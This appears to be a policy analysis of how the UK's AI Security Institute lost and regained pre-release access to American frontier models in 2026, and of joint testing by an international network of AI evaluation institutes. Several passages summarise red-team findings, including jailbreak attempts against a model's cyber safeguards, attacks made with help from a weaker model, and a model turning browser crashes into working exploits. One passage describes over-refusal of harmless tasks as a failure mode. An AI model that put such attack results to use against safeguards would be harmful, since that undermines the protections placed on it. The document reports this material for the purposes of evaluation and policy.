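On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told the US centre in June to stop publishing. The unnamed official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

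An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The UK government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. Politico described a rule that US agencies go first, which is less severe than a permanent ban but could still leave AISI no time to test a model before its release. If the rule covered every new model, either US agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it for pre-release tests, or Astra was an exception.

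On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph as reporting that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes.

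The next day, Narayan said AISI was testing "the latest generation of models" but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so tests of Argon are weak evidence that the restriction had ended. AISI's December results on Zero Energy are better evidence, at least for OpenAI, because they covered GPT-6.2 Astra without its public cyber safeguards. Narayan didn't say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

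Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that one model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Narayan describing the talks with Washington as an effort "to retain access", while the newspapers wrote that the US had restored access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's article on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. That figure measures how long the public had known about the request, which the White House must have made before Politico reported it. By 11 October, AISI had gone 40 days without confirmed access to Mythos 5.1.

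### Why a request was enough

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. The companies whose models it most wants to test are American. They may value its advice, but they have much more to lose by angering their own government.

The US government had shown in June that it could make a company restrict access to a model released against the government's wishes. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners.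 Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

In July the US government reportedly began deciding which organisations could join the companies' restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's unnamed sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. By September, a developer had good reason to think that if it refused a government request, the government might order it to comply.

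According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The assessment gave ministers time to prepare but could not give AISI any bargaining power.

The US had a reasonable security argument. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each additional tester increases the risk of theft. But British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so they need warning too. AISI's tests also help the US, because they have identified dozens of vulnerabilities in American companies' models before release.

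The order of testing matters because testers have so little time before release. If US agencies used all 30 days that the June executive order allows them and the developer then released the model to everyone at once, AISI would get it no earlier than the public.

### Who tested Mythos 5.1 instead

Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is known to have missed. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but its system card for the two versions names several outside testers.

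| Tester | Version | Question | Access or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | How far could it automate AI research? | 10 working days, with its reasoning visible, plus benchmark scores and an interview with Anthropic staff | Probably more capable than public models, but below expert level in research judgement |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | Can an attacker get past the cyber safeguards? | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No general jailbreak; four working attacks, each with help from a weaker model |
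| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | The same | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | The same | Automated attacks on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 harmful or dual-use questions | No working attacks; useful answers to two questions |

None of this outside testing replaced AISI's simulated networks. Three of the four groups tested whether Fable 5.1's safeguards would hold, and the fourth, METR, studied AI research. In the chapter on cyber attacks, the measurements of what Mythos 5.1 could do without safeguards are Anthropic's own. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

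Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, though it said the model was getting closer to the upper one. A model reaches the upper tier when it can carry out whole cyber operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. AISI built its ranges to measure whether models can carry out whole operations, so without AISI's involvement the public had no independent check on Anthropic's choice of tier, which was a close and important judgement.

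AISI could not fill this gap by testing Fable 5.1, even though the two versions are the same underlying model. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a risky cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. AISI could use the public version to study other behaviour or attack the safeguards, but not to measure the underlying model's hacking skill.

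US government agencies may have done that work privately. According to ITPro, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to American organisations similar to AISI. But the US centre was no longer publishing its assessments, so outside researchers could not use any results it had.

### Did having testers in several countries work as insurance?

De Zoete's letter implies that every foreign institute was in the same position as AISI when Mythos 5.1 came out. If so, three institutes planning to test the model would all have missed it.

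Suppose three foreign institutes each have a 20% chance of losing access in a given year because of a separate dispute with a developer. The chance that all three lose it in the same year is 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that the US government shuts out every foreign tester, that figure rises to almost 11%, and adding more foreign institutes could not bring it below 10%.

The UK institute was also a poor backup for the US centre because one government could weaken both. The White House was reportedly behind both the centre's silence and the September request. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models.

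Overlap between different kinds of organisation worked better. METR, an American non-profit, tested Mythos 5.1 when AISI could not, and Anthropic published METR's findings. Such overlap protects against a rule that excludes foreign testers, but not against one that also excludes private testers. It also covers only the subjects that private testers know how to test.

The interruption was limited, because AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra and the reported restriction on new models ended within weeks. But nobody outside the two governments knows what the US agreed to or whether it asked for anything in return. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

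### A legal right to test models

Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to a model before they sell it in the UK. The EU's AI Act already does something similar. It allows the EU's AI Office to demand information and to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, and its terms are public. RUSI contrasts this with the US order, under which a classified threshold determines which models the government may see first.

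A British law would help if a company found testing inconvenient, but much less if the US government had forbidden the company to cooperate. The company would then have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain. Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. The EU's powers do not seem to have solved this problem either, since de Zoete's letter implies that the AI Office also had no access to Mythos 5.1 at release.

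The law would also change AISI's relationship with developers. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI has relied on being a technical partner, and companies that feared penalties might give it only what the law required. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the power to a separate regulator, which could ask AISI to do the tests, but companies might still become more guarded.

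Narayan has not proposed a right of access. Butcher describes amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report more security breaches involving AI. AISI could learn from those reports what goes wrong once a model is in use.

### An agreement with Washington

A memorandum between the two governments would be quicker to arrange than a law and could deal directly with the order of testing. It might let British and American teams test at the same time, or guarantee AISI at least a week of access before release. Even a week would be useful, because GPT-6 Astra typically took less than two days to solve Zero Energy and AISI can run several attempts at once.

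Either government could abandon a memorandum when it became inconvenient. A treaty would be harder to leave but would take much longer to negotiate, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" (Business Standard). The US might also ask for something in return, such as a right to review AISI's reports before publication. That would be a serious loss for the rest of the world, because AISI's public results are one of the main benefits of having a second institute.

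RUSI suggests industry-wide standards for who gets access, when and on what terms. Each developer now negotiates alone and can do little to resist pressure from its government. Shared rules would give companies an established practice to cite, though they would not remove the pressure. Developers would have to agree on what counts as adequate access, which even the EU's code of practice leaves undefined.

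### Models that need no permission

AISI can download open-weight models and test them without approval from the US government or the developer. It can also examine their inner workings and train them further, which companies may not allow with closed models. The US pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). British tests of Chinese open-weight models would therefore give the public information that US agencies currently don't provide.

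However, these models are less advanced. If the US centre's estimate of an eight-month gap held for hacking, and the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, the best Chinese open model would manage tasks only about a third as long as the best closed model could. RUSI believes the gap in cyber skills has narrowed sharply, but that closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult kinds of attack.

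AISI would also be testing models after release, when no one can recall them. It could warn defenders, but it could not persuade the developer to fix a flaw before release. Testing would still be useful, because attackers can do serious harm with models that are already available. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model and custom software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. AISI would not need early access to test how much such software adds to a public model's abilities.

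### More work at home

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and do more to build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. They propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, certify the firms that meet them. The government estimates the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and already has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

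This work would be useful even if AISI never lost access again. A hospital needs to know whether a particular AI system works safely with its own records and staff, and AISI cannot determine that for every hospital by testing a model before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, and the work would take staff time that AISI also needs for its tests. British assurance firms would also depend on American companies for access to any unreleased models they wanted to test.

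They also propose that AISI work with ARIA on research into verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could act as an honest broker on these subjects because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Much of this research could use public models, so a dispute with Washington would be less likely to stop it. But it would not show ministers that the next model could take over a company's network, as tests on AISI's cyber ranges can.

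Some in Britain want to build more AI at home. Narayan has argued that this would give the country more say over AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In June a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reported. AISI might get access to a British model more easily, but it would still need to test the American models that British companies use and that attackers might use against them.

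## The international network and the spread of national institutes

In September 2026, AISI was coordinating an international network of ten national institutes while trying to keep its own access to American models. Members of the network have run three joint tests and published the results. The reports are the best public evidence on whether several institutes together find more than one would alone, and on how much of the work the smaller institutes do.

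### From San Francisco to Seoul

Ten countries and the EU agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In their statement, they aimed for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. Interoperability means one institute can understand and reuse another's results, which is easiest if both use the same methods. Complementarity means each contributes something the others lack. An institute that copied AISI's tests exactly would be highly interoperable but add very little.

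The network first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined as a new member. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. At the meeting, members promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*), which let each member decide how much to share.

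The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

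The new name fairly describes the members' joint work, which is now mostly agreeing on how to test models well. By February 2026 they had agreed on eight points, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that evaluators should say what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should reveal about their methods, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

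Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document at about the same time. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, get a model's best performance and make results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Independent organisations can use the guidance as easily as governments can.

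The guidance builds on an earlier NIST document, so the United States has influenced how other countries test models even though the US centre has stopped publishing its own assessments. NIST (2026) also said the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

The network has recently produced more guidance than joint tests. Its members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later exercises and had found none by October 2026. Guidance takes fewer resources than a joint test, but it cannot show whether two institutes that follow it would reach the same result.

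### The three joint tests

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tests | Singapore in every language, Japan and Australia in one each; UK for cyber |
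| Third, July 2025 | Several unnamed models | Agent tasks involving fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for cyber |

In the pilot, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to Adan and colleagues, other members gave "input", but the pilot report did not list those members or their contributions.

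The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on both models with Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third model graded the answers, and staff at the institutes checked the grades in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages, but within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five kinds of safeguard tested.

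In the third exercise, the models acted as agents with simulated tools such as email and banking. In one task, an agent was asked to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left that message out or asked the user what to do. It failed if it posted the password or refused the whole task, since the task itself was harmless. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the stronger of the two main models passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the weaker one 23%.

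For the cyber part, three institutes gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. All three began with the same settings, then each changed different ones to see what affected the results. The United States did not take part, but the teams used the US centre's version of one of the two benchmarks.

These exercises were all easier to organise than a joint test of an unreleased model, because most of the models were open-weight and the institutes did not need a developer's permission to test those models. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether ten institutes could share the few weeks of access that a developer usually allows before a release.

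### Did a second team catch what the first one missed?

The institutes divided most of the work and repeated only parts of it. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether running the models on a different system changed the results. Singapore also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and the organisers judged the results consistent enough to rely on a single run. Singapore's repeats were a useful check for chance variation, but every run used the same prompts, so a badly written prompt would have distorted all the results.

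The biggest disagreements were about scoring. In the third exercise, the two models used as automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges treated the request as harmless. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers. An institute that relied only on an automated judge would have reported misleading results, but it could have found the problem by having its own staff check a sample.

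The extra teams did bring some improvements. The French team noticed that the instructions asked the judge to work out whether each task was malicious, which the organisers already knew, so it wrote and tried simpler ones. The South Korean team tested several models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tests. The cause of the exception was unclear, but the judge may have passed some answers that it should have failed.

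Canadian reviewers concluded that one model seemed better at protecting private information in Farsi than in English only because it was less able to follow a malicious instruction in Farsi. They had read the agents' work and found many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi, and they expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A team without Farsi speakers could easily have mistaken the result for a stronger safeguard.

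Researchers found the clearest faults in the hacking tasks by reading transcripts, not by comparing the institutes' results. One task's instructions gave the filename "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the models could not reach during the test, and both models failed it every time. A search for error messages suggested that such faults might have affected 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One careful team could have found these faults alone, though it would have had to read many more transcripts.

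The final report also contains mistakes, although seventy people from nine bodies contributed to it. Its detailed analysis shows that raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced the success of a model labelled E and had little effect on model F. The summary of findings reverses the two models. The Canadian and French chapters also give different English pass rates for the same model, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because unscorable answers were treated differently.

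The extra institutes were therefore most useful for covering languages and sharing a large amount of reading. They gave much less evidence about redundancy, because they rarely did the same task independently. A modest change that would provide some evidence is for a second institute to rebuild 20 randomly chosen agent tasks with its own tools and scoring. If 10% of the agent tasks contained a fault, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one faulty task (1 − 0.9²⁰). The second institute could then investigate any result that differed from the first institute's.

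### Who ran the tests and who only helped

Adan and colleagues studied the published records of the three exercises to find out who had chosen the tests, who had run them and who had only translated or scored them. Singapore and the UK led part of each exercise and ran models in all three. Kenya and Canada have not run a model in any of them, according to these records.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff scored and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. When Singapore translated these tasks for its Hindi tests, it replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. Singapore also ran Kenya's tasks and decided how to score them, so Kenya had no documented way to repeat the test when a new model appeared.

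Automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was the only country in the exercise among those where most speakers of these languages live, and it had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues argue that joint testing should give each participant direct access to models and let it lead at least one part of the work.

The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada is rich, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain its role. It may have preferred to work on languages, which would be a sensible division of labour. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

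### Five national designs

Published budgets are hard to compare because accounts often mix annual and multi-year sums, as they do for AISI. The table below compares what five of the network's members do.

| Body | Host or form | Testing and funding | Speciality in the network | Distinctive output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An existing university centre | Ran tests in all three exercises | Testing in many languages | Moonshot, its testing software |
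| Japan | A national institute, set up in February 2024 | Ran its own tests in the second exercise | Translation and Japanese-language tests | None found outside the joint exercises |
| Canada | A national institute | No documented model runs; helps fund the Alignment Project | Farsi and Cantonese | Guidance on what evaluators should publish |
| France | A national institute for AI evaluation and security | Ran variations in the third exercise | Scoring methods | Guidance on what to test when resources are short |
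| EU AI Office | A regulator, part of the European Commission | Ran cyber tests in the third exercise; pays METR for technical help | Applying the AI Act | Code of practice for developers of general-purpose models |

Of the five, Singapore's institute is the closest to a second general testing institute. The others have done narrower work in the network, but their roles have changed. Japan said that its institute would not do its own research and development, but within a year it was running tests. The EU AI Office moved from discussing cyber results in the second exercise to producing them in the third.

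In the joint exercises, members have mainly specialised by language. This is an easy way to divide the work because each country already has people who speak its languages, but it leaves several institutes without a technical subject of their own. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues had proposed a somewhat different division of labour, suggesting that Japan might specialise in the governance of computing power.

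China, India and Chile, which are not members of the network, had also set up institutes by early 2025, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute took part, so Singapore's team had to analyse the Hindi results. India would probably have added more to that exercise than another English-speaking member.

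### The EU AI Office and AISI

The EU AI Office and AISI both develop tests and watch for new risks from general-purpose models, but only the Office can investigate whether a developer has broken the AI Act. By March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the Office had not run any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The Office ran its cyber tests four months later, using settings and software that AISI had helped to provide.

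Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI could lead on inventing new tests, while the Office standardises them and fits them into regulation. The two bodies would then complement each other. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would help a regulator use its powers well, and the test is more valuable if the regulator can act on the result.

The main difficulty is that a company might stop giving AISI its models if it expected AISI to pass the test results to a regulator that could punish it. AISI can avoid this by sharing its methods and leaving the Office to run the tests under its own powers. The Office would then repeat some of AISI's tests, but a regulator needs evidence that it can defend if a company challenges its decision. Some of this duplication is also needed to keep AISI's relationship with developers separate from enforcement.

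### The case for more institutes

The best-supported reason to have more national institutes is to check whether safeguards work in the languages most of the world's users speak. Native speakers found that, in Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid blunt refusals because they would seem impolite, so a foreign reviewer might not recognise that the model had refused.

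A country could supply this knowledge without an institute by lending translators and fraud investigators to someone else's test. But governments also need their own specialists to understand the results. An official who reads that a model has taken over a simulated network has to know whether the network had any defenders, and what a local hospital should do in response. Even a small team that never tests a model can be worth its cost if it helps ministers avoid panic and complacency.

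Adan, Guest and Araujo also argue that wider membership would make the network more legitimate and help it notice problems that a narrow group would overlook. Legitimacy matters if the network's guidance is to become a standard, because governments are more likely to adopt rules they helped write, and companies would find it harder to dismiss a finding as one country's political opinion.

If one institute fails, others can continue the work, as AISI did when it kept publishing after the US centre stopped. However, a single American restriction could shut out every foreign institute.

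### The case against

Few people can design a difficult test of a frontier model, and existing institutes already compete with developers and independent organisations to hire them. If ten new institutes each hired three experienced evaluators from this group, some of the best existing teams might no longer be able to build a test as hard as Zero Energy. New institutes increase the number of people who can do this work only if they train people or bring in experts from other subjects.

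National institutes also duplicate one another's fixed costs. Each needs secure computers, staff to maintain its software, and legal agreements with developers. Adan, Guest and Araujo, who favour wider participation, acknowledge that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute to join the network. They suggest that regional institutes could represent several countries, as the EU AI Office does now.

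Developers may also face tests that reward opposite behaviour. The third exercise counted refusing a harmless task as a failure, but another institute might treat every refusal as safe. A developer that trained its model to refuse more often would then raise its score in one country and lower it in the other, without necessarily making anyone safer. Thurnherr argues that more consistent methods would let companies spend their time on safety measures instead of on meeting conflicting demands.

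Some inconsistency between institutes' tests is useful, though. If every institute used the same questions and scoring, a developer could train its model to pass them and learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Institutes can reduce the burden of differing tests by agreeing on definitions, file formats and the information they request, while keeping some of their questions private and different from each other's.

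### Ten tests or one?

The Zero Energy test took five months to build. Suppose ten institutes each assigned four people for five months to build a similar test for the same danger. Each test would take 20 person-months, and all ten would take 200, or almost 17 years of one person's work.

Now suppose one institute builds the test and two others check it independently. Each check takes ten person-months, so the total is 40. Assume any new test has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that hides the danger, and each checker has a 30% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that the shared test has a flaw and both checkers miss it is 1.8% (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3).

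| Arrangement | Person-months | Chance that every test hides the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate tests | 200 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Three separate tests | 60 | 0.8% |
| One shared test, two checks | 40 | 1.8% |

Of ten separate tests for the same danger, the first three provide nearly all the benefit. The other seven take 140 person-months to build and reduce the risk by less than one percentage point. The institutes could use that time to build seven tests for other dangers.

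The ten-test figure is also far too optimistic, because real tests share parts. If all ten teams used Inspect, and Inspect had a 5% chance of hiding the danger, the risk of missing it could not fall below 5%. The shared test has the same weakness unless at least one checker uses different software.

The table leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of separate tests. Ten results might disagree, and a developer could publicise the two most favourable ones. But ten teams might think of several different ways to attack a network, while the checkers of a shared test would mostly look for faults in someone else's idea. The shared test would also take longer to be ready if checking began only after it was built. Two or three separate tests that other institutes can borrow may be the best choice for an important danger, while one shared test with good checks is probably enough for routine testing.

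### Should some members have more rights than others?

Adan, Guest and Araujo propose three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members and could vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources. Countries that had only begun to work on AI safety would be associate members and could join working groups and see some of the resources. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers and contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent members, probably the UK and the United States, and one to three rotating members.

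The proposal would let the network admit more countries without sending sensitive material to all of them. The network could also include Chinese universities or individual experts if existing members did not want to admit the Chinese government. As observers, companies could contribute technical knowledge without voting on how institutes should test their models.

But the strength of a country's institute is a poor guide to what it can contribute to a particular test. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third exercise, while several richer members did not. If Kenya had been an associate, it could not have led a working group on mobile-payment fraud, a subject it knows well. Permanent seats could also become outdated. The United States was an obvious choice for one in 2024, but it did not take part in the third exercise in 2025, and its centre stopped publishing assessments in 2026.

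A better rule would require members to have strong security before they see sensitive test material, but would assign leadership of each project based on knowledge of the subject. Joint funding, which Adan, Guest and Araujo also recommend, would help smaller institutes run the tests they design.

### What should institutes share?

Thurnherr proposes that before the UK and US institutes send information to the rest of the network, they ask whether it might include a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they should normally share it. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

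By this method, institutes can safely share testing software, definitions of an "incident" and lessons about running an institute. Detailed techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities fall in the middle, because they could help criminals as well as other testers. Results from an unreleased model and access to the model itself should stay private until its release.

These rules would prevent some duplication, but they are least helpful just before a release, when an institute without access most needs to know what another has found and the developer has the strongest reason to object to sharing. Adan, Guest and Araujo likewise argue that sharing results would keep more governments informed when only some have access, but might make companies less willing to allow tests at all.

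Institutes could still share a short list of the dangers they plan to test and the date they expect to finish, without naming the model or revealing results. If three of them were planning cyber tests and none was looking at biological risks, one could change its plans. This would also prevent the "social shirking" that Sagan described, in which everyone assumes someone else is doing the job.

Thurnherr warns against trying to remove all duplication. In a young field, institutes may all adopt the same mistaken method if they share too much too early. As a precaution, a second institute could write down its own approach before reading the first one's. Comparing the two would take little extra time and might reveal an assumption that neither team had noticed.

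### Which tasks should institutes do together?

Sharing information does not settle who should do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues, writing for an Oxford research centre, sort the tasks of AISI and the EU AI Office into four levels:

| Level | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff from both bodies solve a problem together | Jointly testing a model after its release |
| Coordination | Each body adjusts its plans to fit the other's | Agreeing who will test which systems |
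| Communication | They exchange information without expecting a response | Passing on reports of incidents |
| Separation | They work independently | Tests that use secret information or an unreleased model |

The scheme is more useful than a general promise to cooperate because it takes into account the drawbacks of working closely together. Joint work can take more staff time than it saves, and every additional person who handles a secret makes a leak more likely. The scheme also allows deliberate duplication. Where a method is uncertain, for example, the two bodies could interpret the same results separately and see whether they agree.

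The scheme's weakness is that most tasks appear at all four levels. Depending on how sensitive a test is, AISI and the Office could test a model together, agree which of them will test it, share their tools or work separately. Someone still has to choose between these options for each model, and a regulator and a voluntary partner may disagree about which tests are sensitive. The paper presents the scheme as a starting point for policymakers to develop in detail.

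The level of cooperation might also need to change during a project. Two institutes could coordinate on which danger to measure, build their tests separately, then collaborate on comparing results after the model's release. This would give them comparable results while keeping one team's early mistake from spreading to the other.

### The UK's offer to other countries

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries to help make frontier models safe. Downing Street did not say which countries could take part, whether they would receive test results or who would pay. Burnham also plans to seek an international agreement on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards.

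The offer could make many new institutes unnecessary. A country with five specialists might ask AISI to test a model for a specific danger instead of spending years building its own laboratory. AISI could also train visiting staff, who would return home better able to interpret results. The G20 would bring in China and India, which are outside the network, but two network members, Kenya and Singapore, are not in the G20.

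AISI would need more people to do this well, because its roughly 100 staff could not answer requests from dozens of governments and also keep up with new models. The extra £120 million in the Budget should help, but building up a team of experienced evaluators takes time. AISI would also have to decide whose requests came first, and other governments might reasonably suspect that it would favour British priorities.

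Countries that closed or postponed their own institutes would also depend on AISI's access to models, which proved fragile in September. If AISI lost access to a model again, these countries would lose the resulting information too. They would also be relying on AISI's methods, with fewer experts of their own to notice anything those methods missed.

The terms of the offer will therefore matter more than the number of countries that accept it. If AISI only sends finished reports, its partners will learn what a model did but not how to test the next one. AISI could instead let partners run their own tasks on its simulated networks and publish the results under their own names. Kenya's team could then rerun its fraud tests on each new model without waiting for another joint exercise.
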